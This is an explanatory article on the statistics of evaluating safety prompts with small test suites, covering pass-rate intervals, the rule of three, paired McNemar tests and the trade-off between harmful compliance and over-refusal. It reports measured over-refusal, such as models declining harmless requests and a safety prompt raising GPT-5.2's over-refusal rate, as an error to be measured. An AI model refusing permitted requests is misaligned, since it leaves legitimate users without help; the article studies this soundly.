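# Statistical Power and Noise in Small Test Suites for Safety Prompts

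## Safety prompts, test suites and the decision to ship

A safety prompt is text that a developer gives a language model to set what the model must refuse, allow or flag. Teams that run chatbots, forums and other products on language models change these prompts often. To judge a change, they commonly rerun a fixed set of test cases, often a few dozen, and compare the new score with the old one. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects a real change of a given size. With a few dozen cases, power is often low, and the score can also rise by several points by chance. A team that relies on the score to decide what to ship may therefore release an edit that does nothing or discard one that works.

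### Two forms of safety prompt

A safety prompt can be a set of instructions for an assistant, placed in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote 72 such prompts for an experiment in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. The vaguest only name a priority, such as safety. More explicit ones state a condition, such as declining if a request could enable physical harm. The most detailed add a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure.

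The other form is a written policy that a model applies as a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model built to take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with its reasoning. Because the policy is in the prompt, a rule can be added by writing a sentence, whereas older safety classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, without the policy, and must be retrained. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the approach in *Policy-as-Prompt* and expected it to spread. It has since spread, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes platforms turning to it as Google retires Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity.

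Because prompts are easy to edit, teams edit them many times. Often they do so because the rules have changed. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu to test moderation of hostility between men and women, and one policy change altered the correct label of 10,000 of them. Teams also edit prompts in response to unforeseen failures. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build products on language models. One had spent two months solely on tuning prompts. Another put guardrails in the system prompt rather than in separate filters, so as to respond quickly to new attacks.

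An edit to a safety prompt can change a model's behavior more or less than its author intended. Palla and colleagues rewrote a music service's moderation policy in several ways that kept the meaning. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same average accuracy over five runs, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but led the model to different decisions on the same user requests. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, adding explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Teams test edits because rereading the new wording will not reveal either problem.

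### Suites, items and graders

A suite is a fixed set of test cases. Each case is an item, which consists of an input and a criterion for passing. A trial is one run of the model on one item, and the grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the trial passed. These definitions follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, except that the guide uses the word "task" for an item. Most items in a safety suite also have a reference label, which is the verdict the team has agreed is correct, such as "refuse" or "answer".

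Grading a classifier means comparing its verdict with the reference label. An assistant's reply is harder to grade because someone has to decide whether it counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six kinds, including clarifying questions and limited help with a safer version of the request. They note that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal.

Suites serve two purposes, and the same score means different things under each. A regression suite checks that the model still handles what it used to handle. Anthropic expects its pass rate to be close to 100%, so any drop is a sign that something is broken. A suite for measuring improvement, which Anthropic calls a capability eval, contains cases the system gets wrong and should start with a low pass rate. Because failures are normal in this kind of suite, a team learns about an edit only from the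 difference between two scores. Once the model passes these cases dependably, they can "graduate" into the regression suite. Scores from a suite that mixes both kinds of case are hard to interpret, because a fall from 90% to 88% may be noise among the hard cases or a new failure on a case the model must never fail.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A safety prompt can fail in two opposite ways. Harmful compliance means answering a request the model should have refused, or passing content it should have flagged. Over-refusal means refusing or flagging a request the model should have allowed. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) give an example of over-refusal in which Llama-3-8B declined a request for guidance on a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

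Al Hasan and Biswas separately measured over-refusal on harmless prompts and harmful compliance on toxic ones in 21 open-weight models, and found no correlation between the two across models (−0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe output on 0.30% of the toxic ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. A model's overall refusal rate therefore doesn't show how safe it is.

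That comparison is between models. When a team edits the prompt of a single model, the errors more often trade against each other, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment shows why. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA ("false alarms") the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let z convert a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

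d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse any request. Across 13 models, c fell as prompts became more detailed, from 0.51 for vague wording to 0.44 for explicit wording and 0.36 for wording with a default. Meanwhile, d′ hardly changed, with values of 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. More detailed prompts therefore made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

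The result has limits. Ten of the models received 850 requests for this analysis, but the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 each. Each prompt also emphasized a single priority, whereas a deployed prompt balances several. Still, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A safety-oriented system prompt made the tested models safer against harmful requests split into scattered pieces, but raised GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate on 100 harmless queries from 2.3% to 13.3%.

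An overall pass rate can hide a rise in over-refusals behind a larger rise in correct refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports results on XSTest, a public suite of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Adding a safety prompt raised correct refusals from 59.0% to 78.5% and over-refusals from 13.2% to 24.0%, so the model refused 39 more unsafe requests and 27 more safe ones. The overall pass rate rose from 74.4% to 77.1%, but the direction of that change depends on the mix of items in the suite. With the same model and prompt, the rate would have fallen if fewer than about 36% of the items had been unsafe.

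So a suite needs items of both kinds and a separate pass rate for each. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization. For example, a team that only checks whether its assistant searches the web when it should may end up with an assistant that searches for almost everything.

### How teams collect and use test cases

Most of what is known about everyday practice comes from interviews. The five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed kept their test cases informally, often as a list of examples in a shared document. For most edits, they read a handful of outputs and judged them by feel. In one team, three developers held sessions of one to two hours, tried roughly 100 queries in all, and locked the system prompt if the results looked good. Formal evaluation, with a curated set and a human label on every output, was too expensive to do each time, and one practitioner said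 human review happened about once a month.

Larger studies found similar practices. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, of whom 12 began with informal "vibe checks" and 13 used some automated tests. Eleven were trying to make their methods reusable, but most of those had not got as far as they wanted. One participant, who worked on content moderation, had chosen a single combined score because colleagues found it easier to understand than separate figures for the two kinds of error. A combined score is reasonable for communicating results but risky as a basis for approving a safety prompt. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite an earlier study at Microsoft, in which only 36.3% of survey respondents had proper evaluation mechanisms. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case-study teams had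 no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live experiments. Five teams had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. All these samples are small, and the percentages may already be out of date because the field moves fast.

There is little data on how large the suites are, but published advice gives a range. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 items drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes have large effects. Husain and Shankar (2026) write in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that sets for repeated use often grow to 100 or more. People working quickly use far fewer. Lee and Kahng had 16 university students write moderation policies in sessions of up to ten minutes. The students built test sets averaging 7.9 items with a plain editor and 14.2 with a tool that proposed new cases. In both cases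 they saved about four versions of the prompt.

The same experiment shows roughly how much editing a prompt changes the model's verdicts. Lee and Kahng ran the starting prompt and each student's final prompt on 20 items that had not been used during editing. The verdict changed on an average of 3.25 items for prompts from the plain editor and 4.25 for prompts from the tool. Four students' edits in the plain editor changed no verdicts. When a comparison of two prompts depends on three or four items, one chance result matters a good deal.

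OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies for six areas of risk, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, and encouraged developers to adapt them. The accompanying *Teen Safety Policy Pack* pairs each policy with a dataset and tells developers to run it before they ship a change to the prompt. It leaves developers to decide how big a difference in the results should count.

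### An example with 50 items

Take a team whose suite has 50 items: 30 requests that the assistant should refuse and 20 that it should answer. The team rewrites its safety prompt, runs every item once under each version, and gets these passes:

| Correct behavior | Items | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Answer | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| All items | 50 | 41 (82%) | 45 (90%) |

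The overall score is eight points higher with the new prompt. The assistant now complies with one harmful request instead of seven, but it refuses four legitimate users instead of two. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how serious each kind of error is and partly on who uses the product. If these rates held in real use, and fewer than a third of real requests were harmful, the new prompt would handle a smaller share of traffic correctly than the old one.

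The edit looks better under signal detection analysis. With the small correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth apply to rates near 0 or 1, d′ rises from 1.9 to 2.5 and c falls from 0.24 to −0.43, which would suggest that the assistant became better at telling requests apart and readier to refuse. But with 27 correct refusals instead of 29, d′ would be only 2.0, and most of the gain would disappear. The team needs to know whether the edit had any effect beyond chance before weighing the trade-offs.

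The 50 items represent a much larger population of requests, on which each prompt has a true pass rate that nobody can observe. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one if the test were repeated many times with fresh items. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the edit made no difference, so both prompts have the same true pass rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one the team saw if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the edit did nothing. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

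Palla and colleagues report a p-value of 0.631 for the difference between their two versions of the music policy. If the two prompts were equally accurate, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 63% of the time, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. A high p-value does not prove that two prompts behave alike, and these two produced different decisions.

The fourth term, power, concerns the opposite mistake of missing a real change. A test with 80% power for a ten-point improvement will detect an improvement of that size four times in five. If the power is only 20%, a high p-value is almost no evidence against an edit, because most good edits would produce one too.

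The score can mislead for several reasons, and adding items fixes only some of them. The 50 requests are one sample from a larger population, which introduces data noise. The model may also answer the same item differently on another trial, which is prediction noise. Lu and colleagues note that identical content under an identical prompt can get different verdicts, especially in borderline cases. Labels and graders make mistakes too. When a human rater checked 105 of the replies in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the rater agreed with the automatic label on 72. The provider may also replace the model version behind the prompt between runs. Finally, repeated selection can inflate the score, because a team that tries ten wordings against the same 50 items and keeps the top scorer has partly selected for luck, even if it ran every test correctly.

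## Confidence intervals for a pass rate measured on tens of items

In the 50-item example, the new prompt's score of 90% is an estimate of its true pass rate, and a confidence interval is a range around that estimate. If the test were repeated many times with fresh items, 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the coverage of the method used to compute them. On small suites, the formula in most textbooks has coverage well below 95%, so its intervals make a score look more certain than it is.

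Each interval below describes one prompt. Testing whether the new prompt beats the old one requires a separate calculation, because both ran on the same items.

### The textbook formula

Score each item 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p be the true pass rate. Each score then has variance p(1 − p). If the n items are independent draws from the population, the average score has variance p(1 − p)/n. The central limit theorem adds that the average of enough such draws closely follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the center. Since nobody knows p, the formula puts the measured rate p̂ in its place:

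p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for language model evaluations in general. For the team with 50 items, the formula gives intervals of 71.4% to 92.6% for the old prompt (41 passes) and 81.7% to 98.3% for the new one (45 passes).

Replacing p with p̂ causes errors when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 50 items pass, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though the prompt could never fail. If a few items fail, the interval can extend past 100%. With the new prompt, the model refused 29 of the 30 harmful requests, and the formula gives an interval of 90.2% to 103.1% for the true refusal rate. This happens on any suite of 14 or more items with one, two or three failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both errors when they applied the formula to real results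 from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics contest.

The same substitution lowers coverage. Suppose a prompt's true pass rate is 98%. All 50 items will then pass about 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power), and each time the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 64% of the time. Regression suites, which should pass almost completely, have pass rates in this range.

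Coverage is also unreliable at moderate pass rates and on larger suites. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated it exactly in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. With a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% at 17 items but 90.4% at 18. With 100 items, it is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%. Coverage jumps because a suite of n items has only n + 1 possible scores, and so only n + 1 possible intervals, and a slight change in the true rate can move it out of one of them. Many textbooks allow the formula if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but coverage is still only 91.9%.

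### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It tests every candidate value of p and keeps those for which the measured rate lies within z = 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the candidate itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

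The center of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate is. The interval always has some width and stays between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. After x passes in n items, its lower limit is the true rate at which x or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

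lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage is never below 95%, but it is often well above, which makes the interval wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless a team needs guaranteed coverage.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believes about the pass rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

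Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

and the interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

| Method | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 71.4–92.6% | 81.7–98.3% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 69.2–90.2% | 78.6–95.7% | 92.9–100% |
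| Clopper-Pearson | 68.6–91.4% | 78.2–96.7% | 92.9–100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 69.1–90.2% | 78.6–95.6% | 93.0–100% |

The Wilson, beta and Clopper-Pearson intervals differ by about a percentage point at most, which is trivial compared with their widths of 17 to 23 points for the two prompts. Their coverage differs more when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. With 50 items and a true rate of 98%, the Wilson and beta intervals contain the true rate 92% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 98% of the time.

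For suites of up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or an interval from a beta posterior with a Beta(½, ½) prior. For larger suites, they prefer to add two passes and two failures to the results and apply the textbook formula. With this method, 45 passes in 50 become 47 in 54, which gives an interval of 78.1% to 96.0%.

The separate pass rates for refusals and answers are measured on fewer items. For the new prompt, the Wilson interval is 83.3% to 99.4% for correct refusals (29 of 30) and 58.4% to 91.9% for correct answers (16 of 20). The true over-refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, so the team knows very little about it.

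### Simulated suites

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated test results, for which they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 sets. They computed intervals for every set at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate, which is called coverage. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost identical coverage.

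The textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than their nominal level at every sample size. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size.

The bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method, also did badly. It draws many new samples of n scores from the observed scores, with replacement, and uses the middle 95% of their averages as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, so the poor result was not due to too few resamples. Because the bootstrap can only reuse observed scores, if all 50 items passed, every resample also consists of 50 passes and the interval again has zero width.

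The simulation favors the Bayesian method because it draws the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran several more informative tests with other distributions, including one with true rates clustered around 83% and one with rates fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. When the prior did not match the true distribution, the credible intervals were often too wide on small suites, but this problem shrank as the suites grew. Their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the textbook intervals.

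These tests are part of the answer to the common objection that Bayesian results depend on the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the data alone determine the interval. They accept that a prior based on real knowledge could narrow it, but such knowledge is rarely available or reliable, and an arbitrary prior would introduce bias. They also accept the objection that the textbook formula works well enough on large suites, but they see no dependable way to decide in advance how large a suite must be, and the alternatives perform no worse on large suites. A team that does not want to defend a prior can use the Wilson interval, which performs almost as well.

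### F1 scores for classifier prompts

Teams that use a written policy as a classifier often report an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violating items that the model flags. With TP for correct flags, FP for wrong flags and FN for missed violations,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

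F1 is a ratio, not an average of item scores, so the intervals above do not apply to it. Bowyer and colleagues extend the beta method. Each item falls into one of four groups: the three above or TN, the items correctly left alone. A Dirichlet distribution does for four shares what a beta distribution does for two. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is

Dirichlet(1 + TP, 1 + FP, 1 + FN, 1 + TN)

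The team draws 2,000 sets of shares from this distribution, computes F1 for each set, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. In simulations, this interval's coverage was close to the nominal 95%, while the bootstrap's coverage was again too low.

Suppose the 50 items were posts, 30 of which break a policy, and a classifier prompt got the same items right as the assistant did. The new prompt would have TP = 29, FP = 4, FN = 1 and TN = 16, for an F1 of 92.1% and an interval of about 80% to 96%. The old prompt would have an F1 of 83.6% and an interval of about 69% to 90%. Both intervals extend further below the score than above it, partly because the uniform prior in effect adds one item to each of the four groups, two of which are errors. The delta method, an approximation based on the central limit theorem, would give 85% to 99% for the new prompt.

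All these F1 figures assume that 60% of posts break the policy, as in the suite. If only 5% of real posts did, the same error rates would lower precision to about 20%, so most flagged posts would be false alarms, and F1 would fall from 92% to 34%. An interval computed from the suite does not account for this difference.

### When no item fails

A clean result on harmful requests is what a safety team most wants to see, and it is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is f, the probability that n independent items all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

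f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model with a given safety prompt passes all 50 items in a suite, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. A one-sided bound is suitable when the team only cares how high the failure rate might be. A model that complies with one harmful request in 17 would still pass all 50 items about one time in 20.

The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer without a calculator by approximating f as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. The bound is therefore about 6% for 50 items and 10% for 30. A team needs about 300 items without a failure to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

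One failure in 50 items raises the bound to 9.1%. With the new prompt in the example, the model complied with one of 30 harmful requests, so its true rate of harmful compliance could be as high as 15%.

The exact calculation is safer than the Wilson formula when there are very few failures. *Confidence intervals*, part of an engineering statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that replacing 1.96 with 1.645 makes the Wilson interval one-sided. For no failures in 50 items, this gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the failure rate, which is too low. The handbook sets out an exact binomial method for such cases.

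Drug safety specialists face the same problem when a trial shows no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement in that situation and notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. A safety team can likewise apply it to each category of harm. If only five of the 50 items concern self-harm and none of them fail, the exact upper bound on the failure rate for that category is still 45%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a count of zero. In a prompt test, detection depends on the grader, and a grader that overlooks partial compliance can report no failures even when the prompt allows some.

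### Related items

Teams often enlarge a suite by paraphrasing existing items. Suppose the 50 items are ten requests, each worded in five ways. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others too, so the fifth wording adds less information than a new request would. Every formula so far assumes independent items, so it would give an interval that is too narrow.

The size of the error depends on the within-family correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, paraphrases behave like unrelated items, and at ρ = 1, all the items in a family pass or fail together. For families of m items each, the effective sample size is

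n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 3, so the 50 items provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would provide as much as ten. At an effective size of 17, the Wilson interval for a 90% pass rate widens from 79–96% to about 67–98%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 5.8% to about 16%.

In practice a team has to estimate the correlation from its results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With s for an item's score and s̄ for the average score,

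SE²(clustered) = SE²(textbook) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same family. A pair adds to the standard error if both items passed or both failed, and reduces it if they disagreed. On real results from Anthropic's models, clustering tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large.

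Those tests have hundreds of families. Ten families are too few to estimate a correlation well, and after a run with no failures the sum in the formula is zero, so the standard error is again zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors did not restore correct coverage on small suites. Only a Bayesian model that includes the families gave correct coverage at every size.

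That model gives each family its own pass rate, scattered around an overall rate θ. A second parameter, d, sets how closely the families cluster around θ, and the within-family correlation equals 1/(1 + d). The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of passes in each family. It then resamples the values of θ in proportion to those weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. A simpler and more cautious option is to count each family as one item, which passes only if all its wordings pass. The suite then has ten items, and the score uses a stricter definition of a pass.

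### Which requests the interval describes

Every interval also assumes that the items are a random sample from some larger population. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the questions as drawn from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Few safety suites are random samples, and those built from past failures, as Anthropic recommends, are the least likely to be.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. If a team only wants to know how its prompt handles the 50 items in its test, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, which the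 team can measure by running each item several times. If the team wants to know how the prompt will handle other requests, it must also account for the chance variation in which 50 items it chose.

The intervals in this section are for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions, rather than benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, illustrates the difference with results from 22 language models on public benchmarks. An interval based on the simple average and its standard error was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. These gave narrower intervals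 for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. A test of one prompt with one trial per item provides very little data for fitting such a model.

The word "similar" in the definition of generalized accuracy matters when a team picks its items by hand. Items taken from past failures represent requests that an earlier prompt handled badly and that somebody reported. If a prompt passes 90% of these items, the share of users who get the right response is probably higher than 90%, because most requests are easier. The old prompt's score on these items is also unfairly low, because the team chose them from its failures. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the unchanged prompt may pass those items on a rerun.

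Items written by adversaries represent the attacks those people thought of. If 50 such attacks all fail, the 6% bound applies only to further attacks from the same source. Adding more items from that source does not extend the bound to an attacker with a new method. The team also cannot assume that the items it considers hard are hard for the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

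To make claims about ordinary use, a team needs a random sample of real requests, but a simple random sample may contain hardly any harmful ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The team can instead sample at random within each category of request and compute an interval for each. For an overall pass rate, it can weight the categories' pass rates by their shares of traffic.

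## Comparing two prompts on the same items

The eight-point gain in the 50-item example could be chance, but the overlap between the two prompts' Wilson intervals (69% to 90% and 79% to 96%) is the wrong test for this. Both prompts ran on the same items, so an item-by-item comparison can detect changes that the separate intervals don't show.

For example, the model refused 23 of the 30 harmful requests under the old prompt and 29 under the new one. The Wilson intervals, 59% to 88% and 83% to 99%, also overlap, but a paired test gives a p-value of 0.031.

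### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The overlap check would be too strict even if each prompt had run on its own set of items. The standard errors of two independent scores combine as

SE(difference) = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² )

which is less than their sum. Two textbook intervals stay apart only if the difference exceeds 1.96 times the sum. When the standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so the check demands much stronger evidence than the usual 5% level.

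It also ignores that both scores depend on the difficulty of the same items. Some requests are hard for the model under any prompt, and a suite with many of them lowers both scores but hardly changes the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. A student who scores 60% on last year's exam may be no better than one who scores 50% on this year's, because last year's questions may have been easier. If both students took the same exam, a difference in difficulty could not explain the gap.

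### The variance of a paired difference

Miller set out the calculation for language model evaluations, and later work, including Wang's, builds on that account. Let A be an item's score under the old prompt and B its score under the new one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The difference between the two average scores has variance

[ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two prompts tend to pass and fail the same items. For pass/fail scores, it equals the share of items that pass under both prompts minus the product of the two pass rates. In the example, 39 of the 50 items pass under both, so the covariance is 0.78 − 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.042. The sum in brackets is then 0.1476 + 0.0900 − 0.0840 = 0.1536, and the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points. Without the covariance term it would be 6.9 points. To reach the same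 precision with separate sets of items, the team would need about 77 items for each prompt.

If scores under the two prompts have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) The reduction comes entirely from items that are easy or hard under both prompts. Pairing does not remove prediction noise, because the model's random variation is unrelated from one trial to the next.

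Measurements on public benchmarks show how much pairing helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between open-weight models and found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired formula. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula is for paired data.)

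Wang also finds that on most of the benchmarks studied, the variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score, so p(1 − p) can serve as a quick estimate. In the example, the variance is 0.148 for the old prompt alone and 0.154 for the difference. Wang's comparisons are between different models on tests of correctness. Two prompts for the same model may agree on more items, which would make pairing more helpful.

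### The exact McNemar test

With pass/fail scores, a paired comparison comes down to four counts:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| Old prompt fails | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The new prompt fixes six items and breaks two. The other 42 have the same result under both prompts, so they give no information about which prompt is better. Scores of 41 and 45 could also come from four fixes and no breaks, or from nine fixes and five breaks, so the team can't work out the fixes and breaks from the totals alone and has to keep the result for every item.

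The difference between the true pass rates is the probability of a fix minus the probability of a break. If the edit made no difference to the pass rate, the two probabilities are equal, and each discordant item is like the toss of a fair coin. Among d discordant items, the probability of exactly k breaks is

C(d, k) / 2^d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With eight discordant items there are 256 equally likely sequences of fixes and breaks. One has no breaks, eight have one break and 28 have two. The probability of two breaks or fewer is therefore 37/256, or 14.5%. Two fixes and six breaks would have been just as surprising in the other direction, so a two-sided test doubles this figure. The p-value is 0.29.

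This is the exact McNemar test, which for pass/fail data is the same as the sign test. A change of eight points or more in either direction would not be unusual if the edit had not changed the overall pass rate. With eight discordant items, only an eight-to-zero split would have been significant at the 5% level, since seven to one gives p = 0.07.

Statistical significance depends more on the balance of fixes and breaks than on the change in the score. *FutureBench* (2026) compared prompts by how often they led models to adopt a false answer. For DeepSeek-V3, one prompt changed the result on only 27 of 902 items and raised the rate by 1.9 points. But 22 of the 27 changes were toward the false answer, so the p-value was 0.002.

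The same test works for a classifier prompt if an item counts as a pass when the classifier agrees with the reference label. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used it to compare prompts for a model that checks answers for made-up content. Aligning the prompt's criterion with the human labels helped, but elaborating the prompt further made no significant difference.

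### How many fixes are enough

If there are no breaks, the two-sided p-value is 2/2^d. Five fixes give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so an edit needs at least six fixes to pass the 5% level. This holds for a suite of any size. Each break raises the requirement:

| Breaks | Fixes needed, two-sided | Fixes needed, one-sided | Fixes needed, two-sided mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
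| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 |

A one-sided test checks only whether the new prompt is better and does not double the probability. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) used one to test whether a training method improved on a baseline. A one-sided test is a fair choice if the team picks the direction before seeing results and would keep the old prompt whether the new one is worse or no different. A team that also wants to learn whether an edit did harm should use the two-sided test.

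The mid-p column addresses the criticism that the exact test is too cautious. The exact test's p-values move in large steps. With eight discordant items, the three lowest are 0.008, 0.07 and 0.29, so a 5% limit is in practice a 0.8% limit. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, subtracting 28/256 from the two-sided p-value of 0.29 leaves 0.18.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports false alarm rates for each version of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. For 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test at the 5% level had an average false alarm rate of 2.1% and a maximum of 3.1%. The mid-p test averaged 3.7% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario. These averages are probably lower than in a typical study, because the scenarios give extreme pass rates as much weight as moderate ones.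 Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test at all.

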